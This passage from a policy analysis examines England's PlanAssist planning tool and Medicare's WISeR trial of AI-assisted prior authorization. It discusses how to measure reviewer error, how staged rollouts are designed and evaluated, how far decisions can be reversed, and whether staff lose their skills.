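The organisations that built or paid for PlanAssist supplied all the results. OKdiario found that none of the announcements included the number of applications tested, the method for measuring the time saved or the number of mistakes the tool made. No independent evaluation had been published. The newspaper noticed that Google DeepMind gave the saving as "up to" 58 per cent in one paragraph and as an average of 58 per cent in another. The summary of the post by Larter and Thacker uses "up to". If 58 per cent was the best result,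 the average saving could have been much smaller.

A 58 per cent average saving in officers' working time, even if accurate, would not mean that residents get decisions 58 per cent sooner. Urbanist Architecture separates the officer's working time from the time between application and decision, which includes waiting for consultation responses and revised drawings. If an officer spends five hours on an application that takes eight weeks, a 58 per cent saving is 2.9 hours. If the test left out an extra hour the officer spent checking the draft, the real saving would be 1.9 hours, or 38 per cent.

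The time saved could still shorten the queue, because officers could start the next case sooner. But neighbours normally have 21 days to comment on an application, so a four-week process leaves only about a week for everything else. The ministry's long-term goal is to decide routine applications almost instantly. An instant decision after comments close would preserve the consultation but leave officers almost no time to consider the comments.

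Officials also justify the tool by the number of cases it could help with. The government says householder applications make up nearly 70 per cent of the total. Official statistics for one quarter, reprinted by Planning in London, suggest a smaller share, with householder cases accounting for 33,500 of 68,400 decisions on planning permission, or 49 per cent. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an application. On either figure, these cases take up a lot of officers' time.

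### Why "approved unchanged" does not measure quality

A rate of agreement between reviewers and software, such as the figure of over 70 per cent, does not show that the drafts were right. Suppose PlanAssist writes 1,000 reports and officers change a report only when they find a fault in it. Two very different sets of reports could produce the same figure.

| | Officers catch every fault | Officers catch two-thirds |
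|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports | 300 | 450 |
| Faulty reports corrected | 300 | 300 |
| Reports approved unchanged | 700 | 700 |
| Faulty reports issued | 0 | 150 |

Both columns produce the headline figure of 70 per cent, but in the second the council issues 150 faulty reports. In general,

share of reports changed = share that are faulty × share of faults that officers catch

If officers changed 30 per cent of drafts, the share of drafts that were faulty and the share of those faults that officers caught could be any two numbers whose product is 0.3. For example, if 60 per cent of drafts were faulty and officers caught half of the faults, the council would issue 300 faulty reports in every 1,000. But officers also edit sound reports, perhaps to improve the wording, so the number of changes can overstate the number of faults they found.

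A rising figure would be just as hard to interpret. If officers approved 85 per cent unchanged after a year, the software might have improved, or the officers might be reading less carefully. Comparing the recommendations with the final decisions would not help much either. Councils grant about 87 per cent of applications, so a program that always recommended approval would match about 87 per cent of decisions.

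### How to find the missed errors

The most direct way to measure how well officers check reports would be to plant errors. The ministry could insert known mistakes, such as a wrong measurement or a missing tree order, into reports on closed cases and mix these reports into officers' work without telling them which were tests. If officers found 100 of 150 planted errors, their catch rate would be about 67 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 59 to 74 per cent. With the 300 corrected reports in the example, that rate would imply that between about 100 and 210 faulty reports had gone out.

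The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real ones, because officers might catch every misspelt street name and still miss a subtle misreading of policy. Officers might also check more carefully if they knew tests were under way, although a council could reasonably want them to check that carefully all the time.

Blind second assessments would show the errors in real reports. A second officer would assess the same application from the original documents, without seeing the draft or the first officer's decision. Among 100 reports that officers had approved unchanged, this should find no faulty ones if officers catch every error, and about 21 in the case shown in the table's second column. Planners sometimes disagree for good reasons, so the ministry would also need to know how often two officers reach different conclusions when neither uses PlanAssist.

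The ministry can use appeals to look for errors at no extra cost, but they reveal only some errors. A high rate of successful appeals in cases assessed with PlanAssist would be a warning. However, only refused applicants can appeal. If councils grant 870 of 1,000 applications, appeals give no evidence about whether those 870 decisions were right, and only some of the other 130 applicants will appeal. Appeal results also take months to arrive.

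The next phase would be a good time to run these tests. Twelve more councils, including Bristol, Newcastle, Nottingham and Westminster, are joining the first three for a 12-month trial with live applications. They will start in three groups, so the ministry could compare councils already using PlanAssist with similar ones that haven't started. In June MHCLG said it would extend testing if the prototype showed "clear benefits and value in practice", a standard that doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. If the trial succeeds, the government wants to offer PlanAssist to every council by the end of 2027, though councils will be free to decline it.

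### The National Scheme of Delegation

The National Scheme of Delegation came into force on the day that Google DeepMind published its results. The scheme sets out who may decide an application, while PlanAssist affects how an officer assesses it. Neither depends on the other, so a council that never uses the tool must still leave householder applications to its officers.

According to *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions* (2026), by the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore, the new rules applied immediately, even to applications councils had already received, and some councils were refusing to amend their constitutions to comply. Committees may still hear some types of case that meet the referral criteria, including changes to listed buildings and retrospective applications for work already done. A disputed extension might therefore be more likely to get a public hearing if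 the owner applies after building it.

Relatively few decisions are moving from committees to officers. Committees decided 4 per cent of applications in 2024. At that rate, they would have decided about 2,700 of the 68,400 applications in the quarter that Planning in London reported, and some of those cases can still go to committee. But cases that went to committee because residents or councillors objected were more likely than most to involve a real conflict of values.

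### Where deliberation happens now

Ministers argue that the committee reform and the AI tool will both give officers more time for larger schemes, including the 1.5 million homes the government has promised in this Parliament. The president of the Royal Institute of British Architects welcomed the AI experiment on condition that people kept critical oversight. He cited the institute's finding that planning backlogs had seriously delayed projects at 80 per cent of practices and that over 10 per cent had abandoned projects. Planners who tested the prototype told the ministry that it left them more time for the rewarding parts of the job.

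There is also a democratic case for the changes. Applying the local plan consistently respects the choice councillors made when they adopted it. A homeowner should not be refused permission for a reasonable extension because a neighbour knows a councillor. For most applicants, a faster decision from a competent officer would be an improvement.

The LGA, which represents councils, also doubts that one set of rules can suit every area and thinks councils should choose their own arrangements. Its worry about the democratic role of committees is more justified when the two reforms operate together. Previously, an officer might write a report on a disputed extension, and councillors could reject its reasoning at a public meeting. Now PlanAssist may write the first draft of the reasoning, one officer may approve it, and no committee can hear the case.

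Committee hearings on small cases showed officers how elected councillors would weigh a neighbour's light against a family's need for space when policies in the local plan conflicted. Under the new rules, that weighing will depend more on officers and on how MHCLG and its suppliers design and update the tool. Councillors could still supervise it by asking for regular reports on blind second assessments and on the policies where officers most often overrule the draft.

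The government plans to review the delegation scheme in 2028, by which time it hopes to have offered PlanAssist to every council. If complaints or successful appeals have risen by then, reviewers will struggle to tell whether the loss of committee hearings or the use of AI drafts caused the rise. If the review came a year earlier, as the LGA wants, many councils would probably still be without PlanAssist and could serve as a comparison.

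## Staged rollout: Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization

Governments often introduce a new system in a few places before extending it. England is expanding PlanAssist from 3 councils to 15, and the United States is trying out AI-assisted prior authorization on Medicare patients in six states. A limited start protects everyone outside the trial from early mistakes, but officials will learn whether to extend the system only if they plan the first stage as a test.

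### What makes a rollout a test

A useful test needs a comparison group, meaning similar people or places without the system, to show what would have happened anyway. Officials also have to name the outcomes they will judge before they see any results. Suppose they measure 20 unrelated outcomes and accept any change that chance would produce only one time in 20. Even if the system has no effect at all, the probability that at least one outcome seems to change is

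1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

Supporters and opponents could then each pick the result they liked.

An agency can use thresholds to tie its decisions to the outcomes. It might announce that it will add no new treatments if independent doctors find more than 5 per cent of refusals wrong, and will suspend the trial above 10 per cent. It should choose these numbers before launch, because afterwards it will have contracts and a reputation to protect. For the same reason, the evaluator should neither run the system nor profit from it. A separate body must also have the power to refuse the next stage, or the agency can ignore a bad result.

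A launch that merely starts small may have only a list of places and dates. If it expands to more states because a year has passed and the software still runs, nobody has established that the expansion is justified.

A proper test takes money and staff, and it makes the comparison group wait for a system that may turn out to be good. A quick check for errors would be enough for software that sorts incoming forms. The full set of requirements makes more sense when a mistake could leave someone in pain for months.

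### Why Medicare wanted a trial

Under Original Medicare, the government pays for care directly rather than through a private plan. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) explains that Original Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, which Medicare Advantage plans use routinely. In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. CMS (2025) said the trial would help patients and doctors avoid unnecessary care.

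CMS explained its reasons more fully in the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the design document for companies that wanted to take part. It cites estimates that about 25 per cent of US health spending is wasteful and that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary treatment can also injure people. The document cites Nicholas and colleagues, who estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

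Skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that will not heal, are the most striking example. The health department's inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on them had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. It is hard to believe that patients' needs grew as fast. The warning came in September 2025, a few months after CMS announced the trial.

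CMS also had some evidence that prior authorization works. It had introduced the requirement for certain outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment. Half-yearly spending on five of them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips found no harmful effect on emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths. Evidence on AI was thinner, and CMS itself called it "nascent". One Massachusetts insurer reported that its AI tool could process 88 per cent of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, but that figure measures only speed, so a trial was a reasonable way to find out more.

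### How a request moves through WISeR

WISeR began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. It covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine for pain, some neck and knee operations and implanted nerve stimulators. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *[Had WISeR] Gone Through Congress, it Would Not Have Passed* lists the six vendors as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. Each works in one state.

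A doctor who plans one of the treatments can send the vendor a request with the patient's records, either directly or through the regional contractor that pays Medicare claims. The vendor uses its software to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the records meet the rules, the vendor issues a provisional approval that lasts 120 days, and Medicare will normally pay the claim. Answers should typically take three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Launches Prior Authorization Pilot For Select Services In Six States*.

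If the vendor refuses a request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment, but Medicare's contractor will then deny the claim, which allows a formal appeal.

Doctors can also skip the request and treat the patient first. The contractor then holds the claim until the vendor has reviewed it. The doctor has 45 days to send any records the vendor asks for, and the review can take weeks or months. Although the request is formally optional, few practices would want to risk an unpaid operation.

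The software may approve a request without human involvement, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. This makes the software's approvals automated decisions and limits it to decision support for refusals.

The rule does little to ensure that the review is good. CMS set no minimum time for it, and the clinician works for a company that earns money from refusals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that a human reviewer is probably not enough to protect patients, as TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reported.

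Automatic approvals might lead to more refusals. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center point out that companies could use the time saved to have people review more of the cases the AI flags. This would be a good use of their time if the extra refusals were correct. The limited evidence so far suggests that insurers using AI for prior authorization refuse more requests, and reduce care by more, than insurers that do it without AI. The researchers add that little is known about how accurate these tools are.

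### Paying vendors from the savings

CMS pays each vendor a percentage of the money Medicare saves when a refusal lasts. It starts with the average claim for the treatment in that region over the previous 12 months. It then takes off a discount, because Medicare's contractors already refused some of these claims before the trial. In simplified form,

payment per lasting refusal = average claim × (1 − earlier refusal rate) × vendor's share.

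Suppose the average claim is $5,000, contractors used to refuse 3 per cent of claims, and the vendor's share is 10 per cent. The vendor then receives $5,000 × 0.97 × 0.10 = $485 for refusing a claim and nothing for approving one. The 3 per cent comes from CMS's example, but the claim amount and the vendor's share are invented.

CMS tried to limit vendors' incentive to refuse too many requests. A vendor that refuses the same request three times within 120 days gets only one payment. If the doctor resubmits, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year, and it takes the money back after a successful appeal. It also cuts payments to vendors that score badly on audits, speed or surveys of doctors and patients. Vendors pay to process every resubmission, according to a Q&A posted by Warren County, New Jersey, so careless refusals can be expensive for them.

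Most of these safeguards depend on the doctor persisting. Suppose a vendor wrongly refuses 100 requests, and doctors get 60 of the refusals reversed but give up on the other 40. The vendor earns nothing from the 60 and 40 × $485 = $19,400 from the rest. It earns the same amount whether a patient gave up or never needed the treatment. In private Medicare plans, patients and doctors appeal only a small share of refusals, so the lack of an appeal is poor evidence that a refusal was right. An audit could find the 40 cases only if the auditors looked at refusals that nobody had contested.

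The formula also does not subtract the cost of the care a patient receives instead. If a patient is denied an injection and later has surgery, Medicare may have saved nothing, but the vendor still gets its share.

### How the design compares

WISeR has some of the elements of a useful test, although CMS left several important decisions for later.

| Element | What CMS planned | What it left open |
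|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | A trial in six states, with no new requirement elsewhere | Which states to compare and how to allow for differences between them |
| Outcomes named beforehand | Audits, processing times, surveys and possible measures such as emergency visits and deaths | Which outcomes would decide whether the trial had worked |
| Thresholds | A general legal test of cost and quality | Any error rate or waiting time that would halt the trial |
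| Independent evaluator | An independent evaluation with federal funding | A date for its results |
| Body entitled to refuse | Medicare's chief actuary, who must certify the spending effects of a national expansion | Any outside approval for adding treatments or regions during the trial |

Under the law that created CMS's Innovation Center, which runs WISeR, the health secretary must end or change a trial already under way unless it is expected to improve care without raising spending, or to cut spending without making care worse. A national expansion also requires a formal rule, normally with public comment. These are real checks, but CMS can make the trial much larger before the stricter ones apply. The same law prevents courts from reviewing which models CMS chooses to test and how large it makes them.

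CMS was more exact about doctors' performance than about vendors'. It proposed a "gold card" that would exempt doctors from prior authorization if vendors approved at least 90 per cent of their requests. It could have published a threshold for vendors too, but warned only that "a high rate of improper determinations" would reduce their payments and might lead to corrective action.

CMS chose the treatments more carefully. It tried to leave out anything that would be dangerous to delay, such as emergency care, and began with a limited list so that everyone could work through the practical problems. It also postponed deep brain stimulation, which was on the original list. WISeR is therefore better designed than a launch that merely starts small, but CMS can still decide afterwards what counts as success.

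### Delays in the first months

Companies had until 25 July 2025 to apply. By 5 January 2026 doctors were sending in requests for treatments from 15 January onwards. Todd Baker, who had recently stepped down as head of the Ohio State Medical Association, told reporters that this timeline was "quicker than normal" for the federal government. The head of Humata Health, Oklahoma's vendor, called the rollout "aggressive". Executives at other vendors said they were still adding features in the spring.

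Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had been driving two and a half hours every quarter for a spinal injection. CBS News reported that in February his clinic unexpectedly told him he needed approval, so he had to go home and come back about a month later, which brought his driving for that one injection to ten hours.

Washington State's hospital association found in April that procedures that used to take two weeks were taking four to eight, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. The office's figures also showed nearly 100 patients waiting for back injections at the University of Washington's health system. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that doctors there told the Seattle Times about blanket refusals and extra paperwork.

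Accounts like these are weak evidence of how often the vendors were wrong. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who could barely walk 100 yards. WISeR refused part of his treatment plan for a narrowed spinal canal, and he said the refusal blocked the whole procedure. But Medicare covers that type of procedure only in studies that collect evidence about it, so the vendor may have applied the rules correctly. Hospitals and doctors also have a financial interest in fewer checks on their claims.

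CMS's own records, which are harder to dismiss, show that the agency demanded corrective action from Virtix Health. EFF sued CMS for information about the trial and has received about 1,800 pages. TechTarget reports that, in the first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six vendors for information or for plans to correct problems. The requests described slow responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors.

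The agency's monitoring evidently found these problems, but patients still needed approval while the vendors fixed them. CMS could have avoided some of the harm by setting a rule before launch that any request a vendor failed to answer on time would count as approved. This would have let through some wasteful treatment, but the vendor would have lost money by being late.

CMS plans to expand WISeR, according to internal documents that EFF obtained. The plans include more treatments, corrective work with vendors and the gold card. In June the Innovation Center's director, Abe Sutton, had said that no changes to the list of treatments were under consideration.

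### What difference-in-differences can show

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first independent estimate of WISeR's effect in October 2026, in a research letter in *JAMA*, a medical journal. They used a database of more than 310 million patient records from over 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics, according to HealthDay (2026).

Simply counting treatments before and after January could have misled them. Medicare changed other payment rules at around the same time, for example, and these might have reduced treatment everywhere. Neprash and Barnett used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without the policy from the change in places with it:

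effect = (after − before in WISeR states) − (after − before in other states).

Suppose spinal injections fell by 90 a month in the average WISeR state, from 731 to 641, but rose by 20 elsewhere. Without WISeR, the number would probably have risen by 20 in the WISeR states too, so the estimated effect is −90 − 20 = −110 injections a month.

The researchers compared the six states with the other 44 and the District of Columbia, using 2024 and 2025 as the period before the trial began and January to June 2026 as the period after.

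| Treatment | Change in monthly encounters | Percentage change | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% | 109.6 ÷ 0.150 ≈ 731 |
| Other WISeR treatments | −56.3 | −19.5% | 56.3 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 289 |

The analysis counted encounters by state and month. If these figures are averages for one state in one month, the total for six states over six months is about 3,950 fewer injections and 2,030 fewer of the other treatments. The true totals would be larger, because the database does not include every doctor.

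The method assumes that treatment in WISeR states would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the rest of the country. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers tested it indirectly by looking at procedures that CMS had planned to include but then left out. These showed no real drop, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, so a general fall in medical care in those six states is unlikely to explain the result. An event that affected only the treatments on the list could still have distorted it.

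Including January may slightly weaken the estimate, since the requirement did not apply to treatments in the first half of the month. The sample may matter more, because the database, Epic Cosmos, draws on organisations that use one company's record system. If dishonest suppliers of skin substitutes tend to use other systems, the study would miss much of the activity that most worried the inspector general.

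The effect on injections also shrank quickly, from about 21 per cent below the expected level in January to March to 9 per cent below it in April to June. The fall in other treatments hardly changed, going from 21 to 18 per cent. Part of the early fall in injections may have been delay, with some winter injections taking place in the spring once vendors had answered the requests.

### Whether patients needed the missing care

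Neprash said the key question was whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and that the researchers could not yet answer it. The study shows that the approval requirement probably reduced treatment, but this could have happened because the requirement screened out wasteful care or because the paperwork discouraged requests.

Auditing refusals would miss patients whose doctors may have stopped proposing a treatment to avoid the paperwork. An evaluator would also have to check whether patients in WISeR states had more pain, more surgery or more prescriptions for strong painkillers than patients with the same condition elsewhere. CMS has listed surgery and prescriptions for strong painkillers among the measures it may use. If patients did equally well with fewer injections, CMS would have good evidence of waste.

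The study also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because WISeR introduced prior authorization, new software and payment from savings together, and the comparison states had none of them. Ordinary staff using paper forms might have caused a similar fall. To learn what the AI added, CMS would need some regions where people applied the same coverage rules without it. Comparing the six vendors would not help much, since each has its own state and any difference could come from local doctors or patients.

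CMS could use the gold card exemption for a better test. It could identify all the doctors who qualify and exempt a randomly chosen half of them for the first year. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so any clear difference in their patients' treatment or health would probably come from the requirement. The results would apply only to doctors whose requests vendors usually approve, but these are the doctors for whom the extra paperwork is hardest to justify.

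### Congress and the right to refuse

CMS launched WISeR without sending it to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit a new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and gives Congress 60 days to disapprove it by a special procedure. In December 2025, four Democratic senators had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether WISeR counted as a rule. They wanted a quick answer because the trial was about to start, according to a timeline from the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

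GAO replied on 12 May 2026, four months after the launch. Its *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that WISeR was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it. The health department had argued that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance, and CMS had stressed that its criteria for covering treatments were unchanged. GAO thought the new procedures alone substantially affected doctors' and patients' rights, because they could affect the outcome of a claim.

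GAO's reasoning applies well beyond Medicare. An agency can change who gets treatment without changing any written criteria, by changing who checks the criteria, when they check them and how they are paid. In WISeR, someone had to decide how much necessary care it was acceptable to delay to prevent waste. CMS is a public agency with general authority from Congress to test payment models, so it had a better claim to make that choice than a software company would. But GAO's finding means that elected representatives should have had a chance to object first.

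The decision did not stop the trial. Democrats introduced a resolution to overturn WISeR, but the Senate rejected it on 16 July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The vote was 50 to 46 on party lines, according to Common Dreams' *'Their Goal Is to Destroy Medicare'*. An accountable body has therefore considered the trial and let it continue, although patients had already been subject to it for six months.

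WISeR seems unlikely to have failed if CMS had followed the procedure it skipped and submitted the programme to Congress first. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat who sponsored the repeal effort in the House, thinks it would have. But a rule submitted to Congress takes effect unless both houses pass a resolution against it, and the President can veto the resolution. President Trump would have been very unlikely to sign a resolution against his own administration's programme, though earlier submission would have given opponents more time and a better chance to demand changes.

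Congress can also block the trial's funding. On 9 June the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment that would bar CMS from spending federal funds on WISeR or anything similar. The committee has a Republican majority and adopted the amendment by voice vote, so opposition is not confined to Democrats. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) described the amendment as defunding the trial, but it would do so only if it became law. The full spending bill had not passed when Becker's ASC's *Physicians vs. prior authorization* reviewed its progress. The committee adopted a similar amendment in 2025, but the final legislation omitted it.

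Under both routes, the trial continues unless Congress acts. A staged rollout would instead need approval before the next stage. For WISeR, Congress could require CMS to publish the independent evaluation and wait for a vote before adding treatments or states.

### Updates after launch

Approving one stage means less if the vendor can then replace the software. The companies that were still adding features in the spring may have screened requests in May with a different product from the one they had in January.

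The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this problem in medical devices through predetermined change control plans. When a company first asks permission to sell a device, it can describe the changes it expects to make to the device's AI. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA completed its main guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

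Under the guidance, the company has to describe each planned change specifically enough for someone to test it. It also has to set out a protocol covering the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and what result the new version must achieve before release. Finally, it has to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

For example, a plan for software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke might let the company release a version retrained on images from a new make of scanner, provided it still detects at least 92 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the company also wanted the software to recommend drugs, it would need a fresh review, because that would change what the device is for.

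These plans let companies fix problems quickly, and they move the important choices earlier, when the regulator can still refuse them. The 92 per cent figure, for instance, sets how many missed strokes are acceptable. The plans' weakness is that the company usually runs the later tests itself. Test scans can also become outdated, so the FDA still needs to know how the device performs in hospitals.

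Prior authorization software generally falls outside this system, because Congress excluded most administrative health software from the definition of a medical device. CMS asked applicants how they checked their software, but its design document did not specify which later changes would need the agency's approval. CMS could add a similar plan to the vendors' contracts. A vendor might be free to improve how the software reads scanned records, as long as the new version passed a test, but would need permission to change how much evidence the software requires before approving a request. CMS should put any proposal to let software refuse requests on its own through a public process, because that change would remove the trial's main protection for patients.

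The tests should compare each update with the version CMS originally approved. Suppose the contract allowed each new version to wrongly flag five more valid requests per 1,000 than the last. After ten updates, the software could wrongly flag 50 more per 1,000 than the approved version, even though every update had passed its test.

Evaluators would also need the date of every software update. Without those dates, they would struggle to tell whether the fall in injections shrank after March because doctors had learned the procedure, vendors had cleared their queues or the software had changed.

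## Reversibility: which decisions can be undone, and at what cost

CMS could end WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization, and doctors in the six states could go back to treating patients without seeking approval first. But ending the trial would not undo the harm to patients who spent weeks in pain waiting for an injection.

### Four meanings of "reversible"

Officials who call a system reversible may mean that they can restore an earlier version of the software or turn it off. They may instead mean that someone can withdraw the legal decision, as an insurer does when it overturns a refusal, or that someone can repair the effects on the people concerned. They may also mean that the institution could still do its work without the system.

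Suppose software contributed by mistake to a power cut, the demolition of an old building and the delay of a treatment. These outcomes would differ greatly in how far they could be undone and what that would require.

| | Power cut | Demolished building | Delayed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the software back | Quick if engineers kept the earlier version | Quick, but too late for the building | Quick, but old refusals still stand |
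| Withdrawing the decision | An operator can order reconnection | A council can revoke permission only before the work is finished | The insurer can approve the request |
| Repairing the effects | Power returns, but some people may have suffered lasting injuries | Impossible, since a replica is a different building | Possible if the patient recovers fully, but not if the disease has done permanent damage |
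| Working without the system | Possible if operators have practised manual control | Possible if enough officers can still assess applications unaided | Possible if enough clinicians can review requests |

In energy, planning and health, the software is the easiest thing to restore, so a vendor's promise that a customer can switch back at any time is little evidence that harm to the people affected can be undone. Financial losses are easier to repair than most harms, but Australia's repayments after its Robodebt scheme could not undo the distress that false debts had caused.

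Some refusals cannot be undone. If a council refuses permission to demolish a building, the owner can apply again next year, but a patient whose insurer refuses an urgent operation may die before then. An unnecessary operation can also do permanent harm, so neither approval nor refusal is a safe default for every treatment.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that when outcomes are uncertain, people who compare only the average costs and benefits will choose irreversible development too often. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value nobody knows. Preserving the area keeps both options open, which is valuable if people may learn more later, even to someone who does not mind taking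 risks.

Suppose a project will gain 100 with probability 0.6 or lose 120 with probability 0.4. If nobody can undo it, acting now is worth

(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) = 12.

Waiting costs 10 but reveals which outcome to expect. The agency would then go ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth

(0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) − 10 = 50.

Acting now looked worthwhile, but waiting is better by 38. Now suppose the agency can undo a bad choice for a total loss of 20. Acting now is then worth

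(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 20) = 52.

Acting quickly is slightly better than waiting in this case, so being able to undo a decision can justify speed. But waiting would be better again if a bad choice cost more than 25 in total, including the cost of undoing it.

For a delay to be worthwhile in this calculation, the agency also has to learn something from it. If it paid 10 for a delay and learned nothing, the project would be worth only 12 − 10 = 2. People may also have a right to object to a project even if their objections contain no new information about its effects, and the calculation leaves out this reason to wait.

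The agency must also notice its bad choices. Suppose it recognises only half of them in time to undo them. The average loss from a bad choice is then (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 120) = 70, and acting now is worth 60 − (0.4 × 70) = 32. For acting now to be worth as much as waiting, the agency would have to catch 95 per cent of its bad choices. That would be difficult in prior authorization, where few patients appeal and many wrong refusals may never come to light.

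### Collingridge's dilemma

In the example, the agency could learn the answer before it acted. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is often impossible. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know its effects. By the time they do, other equipment, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

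A pilot can reveal some effects early, such as how long a task takes. It is less likely to reveal an effect that takes years to appear or depends on almost everyone using the technology, and delaying the launch would not reveal such an effect either. Collingridge therefore recommended choosing options whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

PlanAssist, which drafts reports for English planning officers to approve, is still at an early trial stage. A council using it could stop tomorrow, and its officers would write their own reports as they did last year. But by 2032 a council might have rebuilt its records around PlanAssist and hired officers who had never written a report without it. By then the council would know much more about the tool's faults but would find it harder to give up.

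The ministry can get evidence sooner by planting errors and commissioning blind second assessments during the trial. Councils can keep it easy to stop using the system by storing their data in a format other software can read and having officers assess some applications without AI.

### How small reversible steps add up

Institutions can also become dependent on a system without making a large decision. The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar process in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). Travellers to Ithaca, New York, chose to drive or fly, one journey at a time, until the railway ended its passenger service. Any of them could have taken the train on the next trip while it still ran, but no single traveller could restore the service after it closed.

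A council could lose its ability to work without PlanAssist in the same way. Each time an officer leaves, the council might reasonably decide that the remaining staff can manage with the software. It could reverse any one decision by advertising the job. But suppose the tool does save 58 per cent of officers' time on householder applications, and the council eventually cuts that team by the same proportion. Without the tool, the remaining officers could assess only 42 of every 100 applications on time. Ministers want officers to spend the time they save on larger schemes, which is safer, because the council could move them back to householder applications in an emergency if they still knew the work.

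The effects of decisions made with the help of software can also accumulate. A homeowner can remove the paving from one front garden, but if a council approves several hundred paved gardens, rainwater may overwhelm the drains. An officer who checks one draft decision at a time would not notice this risk.

Someone has to track how many officers can still assess applications without an AI tool. Before adopting one, a council could set a minimum and require councillors to decide in public whether to let the number fall below it.

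### Whether staff lose their skills

Even a fully staffed team may not be able to take over from AI if its members have lost the skill. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths and the doctor decides how to respond. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors' unassisted detection rate fell by six percentage points after their centres began using AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats this result as a reason for further research.

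A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
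|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, almost none of the gain remained in the last phase. The unadjusted average overstated what the group had kept, because the three doctors who had started with the lowest detection rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in that phase.

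The trial is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The measure also ignores polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would miss any decline in doctors' ability to spot them. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

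AI might even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. This is weak evidence because the study used existing records and included only six doctors.

Deskilling is therefore a real possibility, but nobody has shown how common, large or lasting it is. Colonoscopy is also an imperfect guide to planning or grid control. A doctor using AI still examines the whole bowel, whereas a planning officer given a finished AI draft may stop practising the hardest part of the job, weighing competing considerations.

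New staff may never acquire the skill. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, points out that AI agents may take over the entry-level tasks on which people learn. Householder applications are such tasks for many junior planners. The framework advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and real work to keep them.

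### Rollback and practice without the system

Rollback means returning software to an earlier version. Engineers have to keep the old version and its settings, check that it still works with current data, and record which version handled each case. Without that record, they can stop new mistakes but cannot find the cases that the faulty version already got wrong.

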